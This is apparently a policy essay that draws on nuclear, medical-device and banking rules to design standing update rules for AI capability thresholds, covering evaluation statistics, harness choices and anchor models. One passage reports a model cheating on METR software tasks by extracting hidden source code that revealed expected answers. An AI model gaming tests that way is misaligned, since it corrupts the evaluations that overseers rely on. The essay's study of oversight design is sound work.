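An operator can make mistakes even when using an approved method. The NRC's *Licensee Qualification for Performing Safety Analyses in Support of Licensing Actions* (Generic Letter 83-11, 1983) set out how operators could show they were competent to do their own safety calculations. Many submitted detailed reports comparing their results with measurements or other calculations. The reports took a lot of work to prepare and review, and the NRC usually gave them low priority.

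The NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Licensee Qualification for Performing Safety Analyses* (1995) put forward a supplement that would have ended the need for these reports if an operator followed a set of guidelines. The agency canceled the plan in October 1996. The operator of the Maine Yankee plant had used an approved computer program to analyze loss-of-coolant accidents but had not met all the conditions the NRC had attached to the program's use.

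The NRC's *Issue 183* page records the decision not to reduce oversight, citing the risk that operators would misapply approved methods and the growing complexity of cores that mix different fuel designs. The page was last updated in March 2026 but doesn't mention that the NRC later reversed the decision in a supplement, *Licensee Qualification for Performing Safety Analyses*, issued on June 24, 1999.

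Under the supplement, the NRC (1999) lets an operator qualify by adopting a program and notifying the agency at least three months before first relying on it. The operator must:

- write procedures that state what each method may and may not be used for
- have the method's developer, or someone already qualified, train the people who will use it
- compare its own results with suitable reference data, such as measurements from reactor startup, and explain any significant differences
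- run the calculations under a quality assurance program, and report errors in a method to its developer

The operator keeps the records for the NRC to audit. The operator can't use this route to introduce a new method or change an old one, and the route doesn't cover programs for loss-of-coolant accidents. The NRC focused on the programs' users because, in its experience, they were more likely than the programs to cause errors in safety analyses.

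Travers (1999), in *Proposed NRC Generic Letter 83-11, Supplement 1*, gave the Commission two reasons for going ahead after Maine Yankee: the supplement required operators to obey every condition the NRC had attached to a method, and it excluded loss-of-coolant programs. The first reason is weak, because Maine Yankee's operator had broken existing conditions. The exclusion is more convincing, because it kept the NRC's advance review for the type of calculation that had gone wrong.

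The NRC also concluded that the supplement would not reduce staff oversight, but this is hard to accept without qualification, because staff would no longer examine an operator's competence in detail before the operator began. The agency planned to check through inspections instead, so it could find a mistake only after an operator had made it.

Several companies asked the NRC to define when a change to a method was significant enough to need review. The agency replied that the question was too complex to answer in general terms at that time. Eleven years after Generic Letter 88-16, the NRC had a clear rule for changing a value but no general test for when an updated computer program counted as a new method. An AI developer could face the same question whenever it rewrites a test's prompts or gives the model a new tool.

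### The same layers in an AI threshold

The approving body could divide the invented hacking threshold, which fell from 20 tasks to 17, as the NRC divided the rod limit:

| Layer | Oconee rod limit | Invented hacking threshold | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | The operator can shut the reactor down at any time | Amateurs can't use a model to break into systems they couldn't otherwise break into | The approving body or lawmakers, outside the standing update rule |
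| Duty | Keep the rods within the limits in the current report | Add safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the current threshold | The approving body or lawmakers |
| Criterion | A shutdown margin above 1% with the most effective rod stuck out | Amateurs with a model below the threshold succeed no more often in a trial than amateurs without one | The approving body |
| Approved method | Named documents on reload design | Named versions of the test and the trial, a set number of attempts, and a margin of four tasks | The approving body, at the developer's request |
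| Value | An index of 221.5 at full power | 20 tasks, then 17 | The operator or developer |

The rule could follow the three license changes. First, it would define an update record that lists each threshold value and how the developer derived it. Second, it would require the developer to use the named methods and send each new entry to the approving body. Third, it would apply the duty to any model that reaches the latest value in the record, so the value could change without anyone rewriting the duty.

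Stelling and colleagues found that many AI policies lack a measurable criterion. Duke could check whether a rod position left a margin of 1%, but a developer with such a policy has no comparable way to check a threshold of 17. The approving body would have to write a criterion before it could judge a method.

The NRC's conditions for operators would also suit AI developers, because a model's score depends partly on the testers' skill. Before a developer changes a threshold, the approving body could ask the developer to run the approved test on several anchor models and reproduce their known scores within a stated margin of error. This would show that the developer can run the test properly, but not that the test predicts harm.

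### What reactor physics can predict

The NRC's case was strongest on predicting the effects of a new limit, which is where the comparison with AI evaluation is weakest. Reactor physicists can calculate how a different rod limit will affect the shutdown margin before anyone loads the fuel, and they can compare their predictions with measurements when the reactor starts. AI evaluation has no equivalent theory, so nobody can calculate how many additional break-ins would follow if a developer raised a threshold from 17 tasks to 20.

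A trial with amateurs provides some evidence, but only about the models, people and tasks in it. Suppose the models in the trial solved 17 tasks mainly by recognizing known software flaws, while a new model solves 17 by planning long attacks. The new model may help an amateur much more, even though its score is the same. An approving body can still rely on repeated trials without a full theory, but it should permit smaller changes than if it could predict their effects.

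An error in an AI trial is also harder to detect. At Oconee, engineers can check the rods' calculated stopping power against measurements from the reactor. In the invented case, the same trial is used to set the threshold and to show that it meets the criterion. If the trial recruited unusually unskilled amateurs, the threshold would be too high but would still appear to meet the criterion. The approving body could reduce this risk by having a separate team run a second trial with different participants.

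The NRC had also reviewed these limits cycle after cycle before it stopped, and knew that the values usually changed little. AI regulators have no such record. An approving body could build one by deciding the first several changes case by case and checking whether the proposed method would have given the same answers and caught the same errors as its reviewers.

The NRC did not let operators qualify themselves to use loss-of-coolant programs, despite well-tested physics and years of experience. An approving body that followed this example would check a developer's competence before accepting any new threshold for the most severe harms, such as help with biological weapons.

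## Writing the update procedure: change plans for medical devices

A reactor operator calculates a new limit, but an AI developer would first have to run trials and tests. A standing update rule for AI therefore needs written steps for collecting evidence, judging it and dealing with a bad result. The FDA already approves such procedures for medical devices. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make to a device and explains how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorizes both, the manufacturer may make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

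### The statute and the guidance

Makers of AI devices expect to retrain their software, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. The FDA proposed change plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and in December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to authorize them.

Section 515C (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*) covers two routes to market. The FDA approves high-risk devices on evidence of their own safety and effectiveness. For most moderate-risk devices, it grants clearance if the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. On either route, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get an unsafe or ineffective device authorized by promising to improve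 it later. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes.

Another condition limits gradual drift. After a manufacturer changes a device under its plan, nobody may use the changed version as a predicate unless the FDA later clears it. Until then, comparisons must use the version the FDA authorized.

Both conditions would suit AI thresholds. An approving body should accept a starting value only if that value would be acceptable without any updates, and it should compare each later value with the last one the body itself approved.

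FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in 2025, on August 18 according to the National Law Review, and kept the same three parts.

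### Listing the planned changes

The FDA recommends that a change plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each one, the manufacturer should give the reason, the performance it expects and how often it plans to make the change. It should also explain whether the software will update itself or a person must act, and whether every device will change or only those at certain hospitals.

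Suitable changes include retraining the software to make it more accurate, accepting images from another brand of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of patients the device already covers. The FDA will consider changes that software makes automatically, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on the range of those changes.

For an AI threshold, an entry on such a list could be "recalculate the value after a trial of the approved design with at least 200 new participants", which would be specific enough for a reviewer to judge. "Update the value as the science develops" would be far too vague.

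### The modification protocol

The protocol has four components, and a manufacturer should address all of them for every change on the list.

**Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data, who will decide the correct diagnosis for each case, and how it will keep test data away from the people developing the software. The FDA also asks what happens if the manufacturer uses the same test data several times. Developers can use each result to fit the software to the test, even if they never train on the test data. AI developers who run the same benchmark on every new model have the same problem.

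**Retraining.** The manufacturer identifies which parts of the software it may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a set amount of new data or evidence that the patient population has changed.

To evaluate performance, the manufacturer sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing it with the previous version shows whether the latest change made the device worse, and comparing it with the original shows whether several small losses have added up.

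In the update procedure, the manufacturer explains how it will install the change, inform users, revise the label and monitor the device afterward. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

The FDA suggests a table that matches each change to the method for each component, so a reviewer can see at once if a manufacturer has listed a change without explaining how to test it.

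### The impact assessment

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol will control those risks. The manufacturer must also consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

Changes to an AI threshold can each look reasonable alone but interact in ways a reviewer would notice only by considering them together. Suppose a developer starts giving models ten attempts at each task instead of one. Scores rise, so more models reach the threshold and the duty begins earlier, as intended. In the same month, the developer converts the threshold to a repaired version of the test by comparing the anchor models' old one-attempt scores with their new ten-attempt scores. The conversion raises the threshold to match the higher scores, which cancels the tightening.

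### Changes outside the plan and failed tests

A plan can't change a device's intended use. The FDA also expects nearly all changes to stay within the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, because the agency would struggle to judge in advance whether the device would be safe for other conditions or patients.

The agency illustrates the limit with an imaginary hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software still detects instability about as well as the original. One retrained version meets both conditions, and the manufacturer may release it. Another predicts instability before it begins. Although this looks like an improvement, the manufacturer needs a new application before it can claim the ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

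If a listed change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the device as it was. But according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the final guidance clarified that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks the change. If the manufacturer finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, it may run the test again.

This exception makes sense when a file is corrupted, for example, but it would be risky for AI thresholds. A developer that disliked the result of a trial could usually find something wrong with the participants. If an unsafe value has a 5% chance of passing one trial, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. An approving body should therefore decide for itself whether to allow a repeat, and should see every result.

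A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new application. If it sells the changed device without one, the FDA can go to court to seize the device or stop its sale. Rewriting the plan generally requires a new application too, and the agency asks for a version with the edits marked. When a manufacturer submits an application for any other reason, it summarizes the changes it has already made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. The agency may also authorize a device without its plan if the two sides can't agree on one. An approving body for AI should also be able to accept a threshold while refusing the rule for updating it.

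The FDA lets a manufacturer skip a planned change without counting that as a departure from the plan. This would not work for AI thresholds, because an AI developer could then make only the planned changes that loosen them.

### Fibresolve: a plan in use

Imvaria's Fibresolve examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It classifies each scan as either suggestive of the disease or inconclusive, and doctors consider the result alongside other tests. The FDA (2025) cleared a change plan for the device on November 7, 130 days after receiving the application, according to the agency's database.

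Imvaria may redesign the model, train it on new data, or add information such as age, sex and lung function to the scans. The public summary gives a reason, a testing method and an impact assessment for each change, but the testing methods and impact assessments hardly differ between changes. Imvaria must show that each new version is substantially equivalent to the previous one, using the statistical standards of the original authorization. The summary requires the new version to be "non-inferior" but doesn't specify how much worse it could be and still pass.

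The missing figures appeared almost nine months later in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which describes an update made under the plan. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper. Version 2 adds a second model that uses age, sex and lung capacity together with the scan. If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1. The researchers ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

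| Measure | Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease whom the software flags) | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag) | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity | Loss of less than 10 points | – | Gain of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval: −1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity | Loss of less than 10 points | – | Gain of 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

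Version 2 passed because even the lower ends of the confidence intervals were far from a ten-point loss. It found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, which is not a clear improvement. For 29 of the 300 patients, version 2 had no lung measurement and used version 1 instead, so the two could not differ.

If Imvaria compared each version only with the previous one, the ten-point margin would allow sensitivity to fall from 41% to 32% and then to 23%. The 30% minimum would rule out the second fall. An AI threshold needs both a fixed minimum and a margin for the same reason.

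The example also shows how a plan can preserve old weaknesses. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* explains the original authorization and records the agency's disagreement with the study's main criteria. Imvaria compared the device's sensitivity with that of an expert panel which, following strict rules, had identified only 13% of the patients who had the disease. For specificity, it used a fixed 80% as the comparison, although the same experts had reached 96%. The FDA objected that both comparisons favored the device. It still authorized Fibresolve, judging that the evidence as a whole suggested a small probable benefit, and the change plan then adopted the original statistical standards.

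The FDA had also worried that the scans, which dated from 2005 to 2018, might not represent modern equipment, and required a further study after the device went on sale. Imvaria tested version 2 on the same scans, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an independent validation. In the 137 scans thin enough for the device's authorized use, version 2 had a specificity of 84.5% (confidence interval 76.0% to 90.4%), so the results don't rule out a specificity below 80%.

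Outsiders can't fully reconstruct the plan from these documents. The 2026 paper gives a 30% minimum for sensitivity and describes the criteria as unchanged, but the FDA's account of the original study doesn't include that minimum among the main criteria. The paper also treats the plan as part of the original authorization, whereas the FDA's letter shows that the agency cleared the plan in November 2025. A body approving an update rule for an AI threshold could avoid such confusion by publishing the numerical criteria on the day it accepts the rule, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

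### How widely manufacturers use change plans

Most AI medical devices still don't have a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. More than half were for radiology. The final guidance came out in December of that year, so the share may have grown since.

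The FDA recommends that public summaries cover the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. Manufacturers may withhold trade secrets. Fibresolve's summary describes the performance requirements in words, without numbers.

The evidence doesn't show whether patients received better or worse care after a device changed. The 2024 survey counts plans but doesn't follow the devices, and the Fibresolve study uses stored scans. An approving body can therefore borrow the structure of these plans, but it can't cite them as proof that advance approval keeps people as safe as separate reviews do. It is also unclear whether plans get changes to users sooner. The law firm Ropes & Gray raised this question after the December 2024 guidance, noting that a plan takes substantial work at the start.

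### A related protocol for medicines

Drug manufacturers have a similar tool for changing how they make a medicine, for example by moving production to another factory. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry, calls this a post-approval change management protocol in its 2019 guideline Q12. The regulator first approves the planned change, the tests and the acceptance criteria. The company then runs the tests and reports the results, usually through a lighter procedure than the change would otherwise need. Depending on the risk, the company may still have to wait for approval.

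The maker of a device with a change plan normally keeps the test results in its own files. For AI thresholds, an approving body could require more for loosening than for tightening. A developer could tighten a threshold immediately and report the change, but before loosening one it would have to submit its evidence and wait, perhaps 30 days, to give the approving body time to object.

### When the standard itself moves

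Fibresolve's developers changed a product and tested it against a standard they couldn't change, because each patient either had the disease or didn't. A standing update rule lets an AI developer change the standard itself. If the developer raises a threshold, its own models can pass more easily, and testing them against the new value can't show whether that value is right.

The approving body therefore has to fix a set of known cases, in addition to the safety goal and the criterion, which also stayed fixed for the reactor limits. The developer would use these cases as the 83 patients were used. They could be models that earlier trials have sorted into those that help amateurs break into systems and those that don't. A new threshold passes only if every model known to help amateurs still reaches it. The approving body could also limit how many harmless models reach it, so that the developer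 doesn't have to restrict them for no benefit.

Few dangerous models will be available for testing a threshold. If a threshold flags all ten dangerous models in a test set, it could still miss up to 26% of similar models, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, the developer would need to test it on 59 dangerous models and have it flag every one. Both figures assume that the models are independent examples, but many share training data and designs. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is good, though the test can still expose a bad one.

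When an update to a medical device fails, patients keep a version that the FDA has found to be safe and effective, but a failed threshold update may also leave an unsafe value in place. Suppose a second trial suggests lowering the invented hacking threshold from 20 tasks to 17, but too few amateurs finish the trial for it to meet the protocol. Keeping the threshold at 20 would mean ignoring a warning. The developer should use the stricter of the two values until the approving body decides.

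### A template for an AI threshold

The template below applies the three parts of a device plan to the invented hacking threshold. Its numbers are only examples of how specific the text should be.

| Part | What the developer writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned changes** | Each permitted change, its reason and its expected frequency | Recalculate the threshold after each new trial, about once a year; convert it whenever testers repair the test |
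| | Changes that need separate approval | A different kind of attacker or attack, a new margin, or a value outside 14 to 24 |
| **Protocol: data** | Who runs the trial, who takes part and how the tasks stay secret | A separate team recruits at least 200 amateurs who have not taken part before; the developer can't see the tasks |
| **Protocol: calculation** | The steps from results to value | Find the lowest score at which a model helps amateurs succeed, then subtract four |
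| **Protocol: acceptance** | The checks a new value must pass | Every model known to help amateurs reaches the new value, and a second team gets the same value from the raw results |
| **Protocol: failure** | What applies in the meantime, and who may allow a repeat | The stricter of the old and new values applies; the developer reports the failure within five days, and only the approving body may allow another trial |
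| **Protocol: putting into effect** | Starting dates, notices and how to reverse a change | Tightening is compulsory and immediate for unreleased models; loosening waits 30 days for objections; after a reversal, models released in the meantime must meet the restored value |
| **Impact assessment** | The risks of each change, of changes made together, and of all changes since the last approval | Check that a conversion to the repaired test doesn't cancel an allowance for more attempts |

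A third trial shows how the permitted range and the acceptance check work together. The second trial found that amateurs could succeed with help from a model that solves 21 tasks, so the threshold fell to 17. In the third trial, amateurs begin to succeed only with models that solve 27. The calculation gives 23, which is inside the permitted range of 14 to 24. But a threshold of 23 would let the developer release the 21-task model without safeguards, even though the second trial showed that it helps amateurs, so the new value fails the acceptance check and the threshold stays at 17. The developer must then send both trials to the approving body, which must work out why the results differ.

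## Setting the formula, the bounds and the trigger

The template for the invented hacking threshold subtracts four tasks from a trial result and keeps the answer between 14 and 24. An approving body needs reasons for numbers like these, and a developer needs to know which events require it to recalculate. Bank regulators have used this kind of formula since the 1990s. They let a bank estimate its own trading risk, compare the estimates with the bank's results, and raise its capital requirement by a published amount if losses exceed the estimates too often.

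### How bank regulators count bad days

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital against possible losses. A bank allowed to calculate the amount with its own model can save money by using one that understates the risk. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced a check on this. The committee is a group of central banks and bank regulators whose members put its standards into their national rules.

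Each trading day, the bank's model estimates its value-at-risk, the loss the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, the day counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, whose current version dates from January 2023, sorts the count into three zones and assigns each count a multiplier. The bank applies this multiplier to its model's risk estimate when calculating its capital requirement. The committee calls the middle zone amber, but it is often known as yellow.

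| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model lands here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| Amber | 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 or 1.92 | 10.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | About 1 in 4,000 |

The last column comes from the binomial formula. If each day has a 1% chance of being an exception, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

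P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding the results for five to nine exceptions gives 10.8%, so about one accurate model in nine will land in amber in any given year.

The opposite mistake, passing an inaccurate model, is more common. A model whose figure covers only 98% of days produces exceptions twice as often as it should, but it will still stay in the green zone 44% of the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that the committee rejected a single cut-off because no number of exceptions would make both mistakes rare. A cut-off at ten would almost never penalize an accurate model, but it would miss 97% of models with 98% coverage.

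The committee therefore made the multiplier rise in steps. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's figure covers 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.13 times the loss exceeded on 2%, and 1.50 × 1.13 is 1.70. The same calculation for seven exceptions gives 1.83, which also matches the table. The committee warned that extreme losses may be more common than a normal distribution predicts, in which case the bank would need a larger increase.

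Several details let the rule run with little supervision. If the bank can't calculate its risk figure or its profit or loss for a day, that day counts as an exception, so the bank gains nothing by losing data. The bank also counts exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using what they would have been without that day's trading, and the higher count applies. In the red zone, the regulator automatically raises the multiplier or may forbid the bank to use the model. The rule is less automatic in the amber zone, where regulators should ask the bank for more information before they act.

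An AI threshold is harder to update by rule because the rule would change the standard itself. The Basel formula changes only how much capital a bank must hold and, like a device change plan, leaves the standard fixed. A bank also learns every day whether its losses exceeded its estimate, whereas nobody can count the break-ins that a hacking threshold prevented. An approving body can still copy how the committee chose its zones, which was to calculate how often each cut-off would give a wrong answer before adopting one.

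### How many runs a score needs

AI tests often have far fewer than 250 results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

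The success rate doubled, but ten attempts are too few to show that the model's ability did. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. Three successes in ten give a range of 11% to 60%, and six give 31% to 83%. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI had better evidence of improvement from a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which the newer version also completed and no model had solved before. The newer version is probably stronger, but a rule that used only the two counts would have little basis for acting on the difference.

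Many evaluators use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simple method also works poorly when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all ten attempts, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval allows a true rate of up to 28%. This matters for safety tests because a developer's case for releasing a model may rest on the model repeatedly failing a task. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares more methods and also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

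The interval can be turned around to find a minimum number of attempts. It is widest when the success rate is 50%, and there the number needed for a margin of *h* on either side is

*n* = *z*²/4*h*² − *z*²

The developer needs 93 attempts for a margin of error of ten percentage points and 381 for a margin of five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time, the approving body needs about 42 attempts with each.

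Long tasks make this expensive. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, so 93 attempts could use 9.3 billion. Those attempts would also show only how reliably the model attacks one network. An approving body that cares about networks in general should ask for more networks as well as more attempts on each.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how to divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 model outputs, its method usually gave narrower intervals than spreading the runs evenly, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Testers using this method choose every run before they see any results. A standing update rule should require the same, because a developer that can stop testing at any time could stop when its model's score dips below the threshold.

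The approving body must also decide what to do when the interval includes the threshold. Suppose a duty begins at a 40% success rate. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts scores below 40%, but its true rate could be as high as 60%. If it succeeds in 30 of 100, the interval narrows to between 22% and just under 40%. The approving body could treat a model as below the threshold only when its whole interval is below, and require temporary safeguards while the developer runs more tests. Uncertainty would then count against the developer, who could reduce it by testing more.

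This approach will flag some models that are below the threshold. A model that succeeds 35% of the time would need about 370 attempts to show that it is below the threshold, even if the results matched its true rate exactly. Such a model is close enough to the threshold that temporary safeguards seem reasonable, but the approving body should know this number before it adopts the rule.

### One model with several scores

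Repeating a test doesn't correct for a poor setup. Testers connect a model to a test through a harness, the software that shows the model each task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports what happened when testers changed the harness for a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, which measure learning and planning rather than safety.

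Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which let it keep only the notes it wrote. Its best score rose to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also let it keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of losing them. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

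OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI enabled two settings that changed how the harness handled memory. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its own products already used both settings, so customers were getting the stronger version.

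A reader can easily mistake a change of harness for progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT‑5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which was still a large improvement, but a formula that used 99.9% and 7.8% would have overstated it.

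The choice of harness depends on what the score is for. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it lets people compare models from different companies on equal terms. For a similar reason, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of hacking tests, although it knows this understates their abilities. But to decide whether a model is dangerous, the developer should use the strongest setup that attackers could plausibly have. An approved method should therefore name a fixed setup for converting thresholds between tests and a stronger one for deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. If testers derived the threshold with the weaker setup, the duty may begin somewhat early, which is the safer error.

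Scoring choices can matter even more than the harness. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT‑5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

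| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a duty began at 24 hours, the first estimate would be below the threshold and the other two above it. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

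The approving body has to decide before the test how to score cheating, as it does with refusals, and the right choice depends on the danger being tested. A model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the engineering work. But if the test is meant to measure hacking, breaking into the scoring system is evidence of that skill, and counting it as failure would make the model look safer than it is.

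Even the statistics applied after scoring can change a result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error whose correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. A correction like this could bring a model back below a fixed threshold and end the duties triggered by crossing it. The developer should treat such a correction as loosening, even though the threshold's value hasn't changed.

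### Anchor models in practice

Models make good anchors because the same model can take both the old and the new test without getting tired or learning from the first. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this advantage to put separately analyzed groups of questions on one scale by matching the average and spread of the models' results in each group. School exam designers do something similar with pupils who sit two versions of an exam, but they can rarely get every pupil to answer every question.

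METR's own revision shows how conversion works when the tasks and software change together and only some models are re-measured. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved its tests to new software. It recalculated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some needed major changes to the way they used tools. To see how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. It concluded that the new set of tasks and random variation accounted for most of the change in time horizons.

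The new results did not all change by the same proportion. One version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Suppose a duty had begun at 100 minutes on the old tasks. Drawing a straight line between OpenAI's o3, which rose from 94 to 121 minutes, and GPT-5 gives a new threshold of about 134 minutes. Scaling the threshold by GPT-4's change would give 43. An approving body should therefore require anchor models on both sides of the threshold and as near to it as possible. The 134-minute figure would still be rough, because METR's estimates have wide intervals.

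The rule should also require the developer to preserve working copies of the anchor models for the approving body, because nobody can run a withdrawn model on a later test. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, uses a frozen set of 20 strong and weak anchor models. Its version numbers show which changes keep scores comparable. A small correction leaves scores comparable, a larger change may replace some anchors but keeps the scale roughly the same, and a major version uses a new set of anchors, so its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A rule for AI thresholds could let the developer make the first two kinds of change itself and require approval for the third.

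A larger system can connect models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores. This is the method behind Epoch AI's index. The formula is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns the result into an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

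The method treats ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that included images. A model that is unusually good at hacking could look less dangerous on a general scale than it is, so anchors for a hacking threshold should come from hacking tests. The method's estimates are also least certain for new, difficult benchmarks on which few models have done well, and testers often choose these to replace tests that have become too easy.

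### A worked example: four events under one rule

The following example is invented. It uses percentages instead of the task counts in the earlier hacking case. A developer must add safeguards to any model that scores at least 40% on a hacking test. The approving body has accepted a harder replacement test and a standing update rule with these terms:

- On the new test, the threshold must stay between 15% and 30%.
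- The developer may raise the threshold by no more than five percentage points in any 12 months. Converting it to a new test doesn't count toward this limit, because the two tests use different scales.
- The developer must apply a lower value within the bounds immediately.
- The formula lapses when the leading models score above 90%.

When the testers replace the old test, they run three anchor models on both versions with the same harness:

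| Anchor model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 12% |
| B | 50% | 28% |
| C | 70% | 46% |

The old threshold of 40% lies halfway between A and B, so the new value lies halfway between their new scores:

12 + (40 − 30)/(50 − 30) × (28 − 12) = 20

The threshold becomes 20%, which is within the bounds. The anchors suggest that the new threshold requires about the same ability as the old one, even though the number is much lower.

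The testers can use model C as a check. If they leave out B and draw a line from A to C, they predict that B will score 29% on the new test, close to its actual 28%. Other formulas give similar thresholds. An S-shaped curve between A and B gives 19.1%, and matching the average and spread of all three anchors gives 20.2%. The approved method still has to name one formula, since a model that scored 19.5% would reach the first threshold but not the second.

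Random error is a bigger problem than the shape of the line. If each anchor's score came from 200 independent attempts, the converted threshold would have a 95% margin of error of about five points either way, which is as much as the rule allows the threshold to move in a year. With 1,000 attempts per score, the margin would fall to about 2.4 points. The approving body could set the minimum number of attempts by deciding how much of the permitted movement may be noise.

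Next, the developer improves the harness it uses to run one of its models. The model had scored 18% and needed no safeguards. It now scores 25%, so it needs them, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

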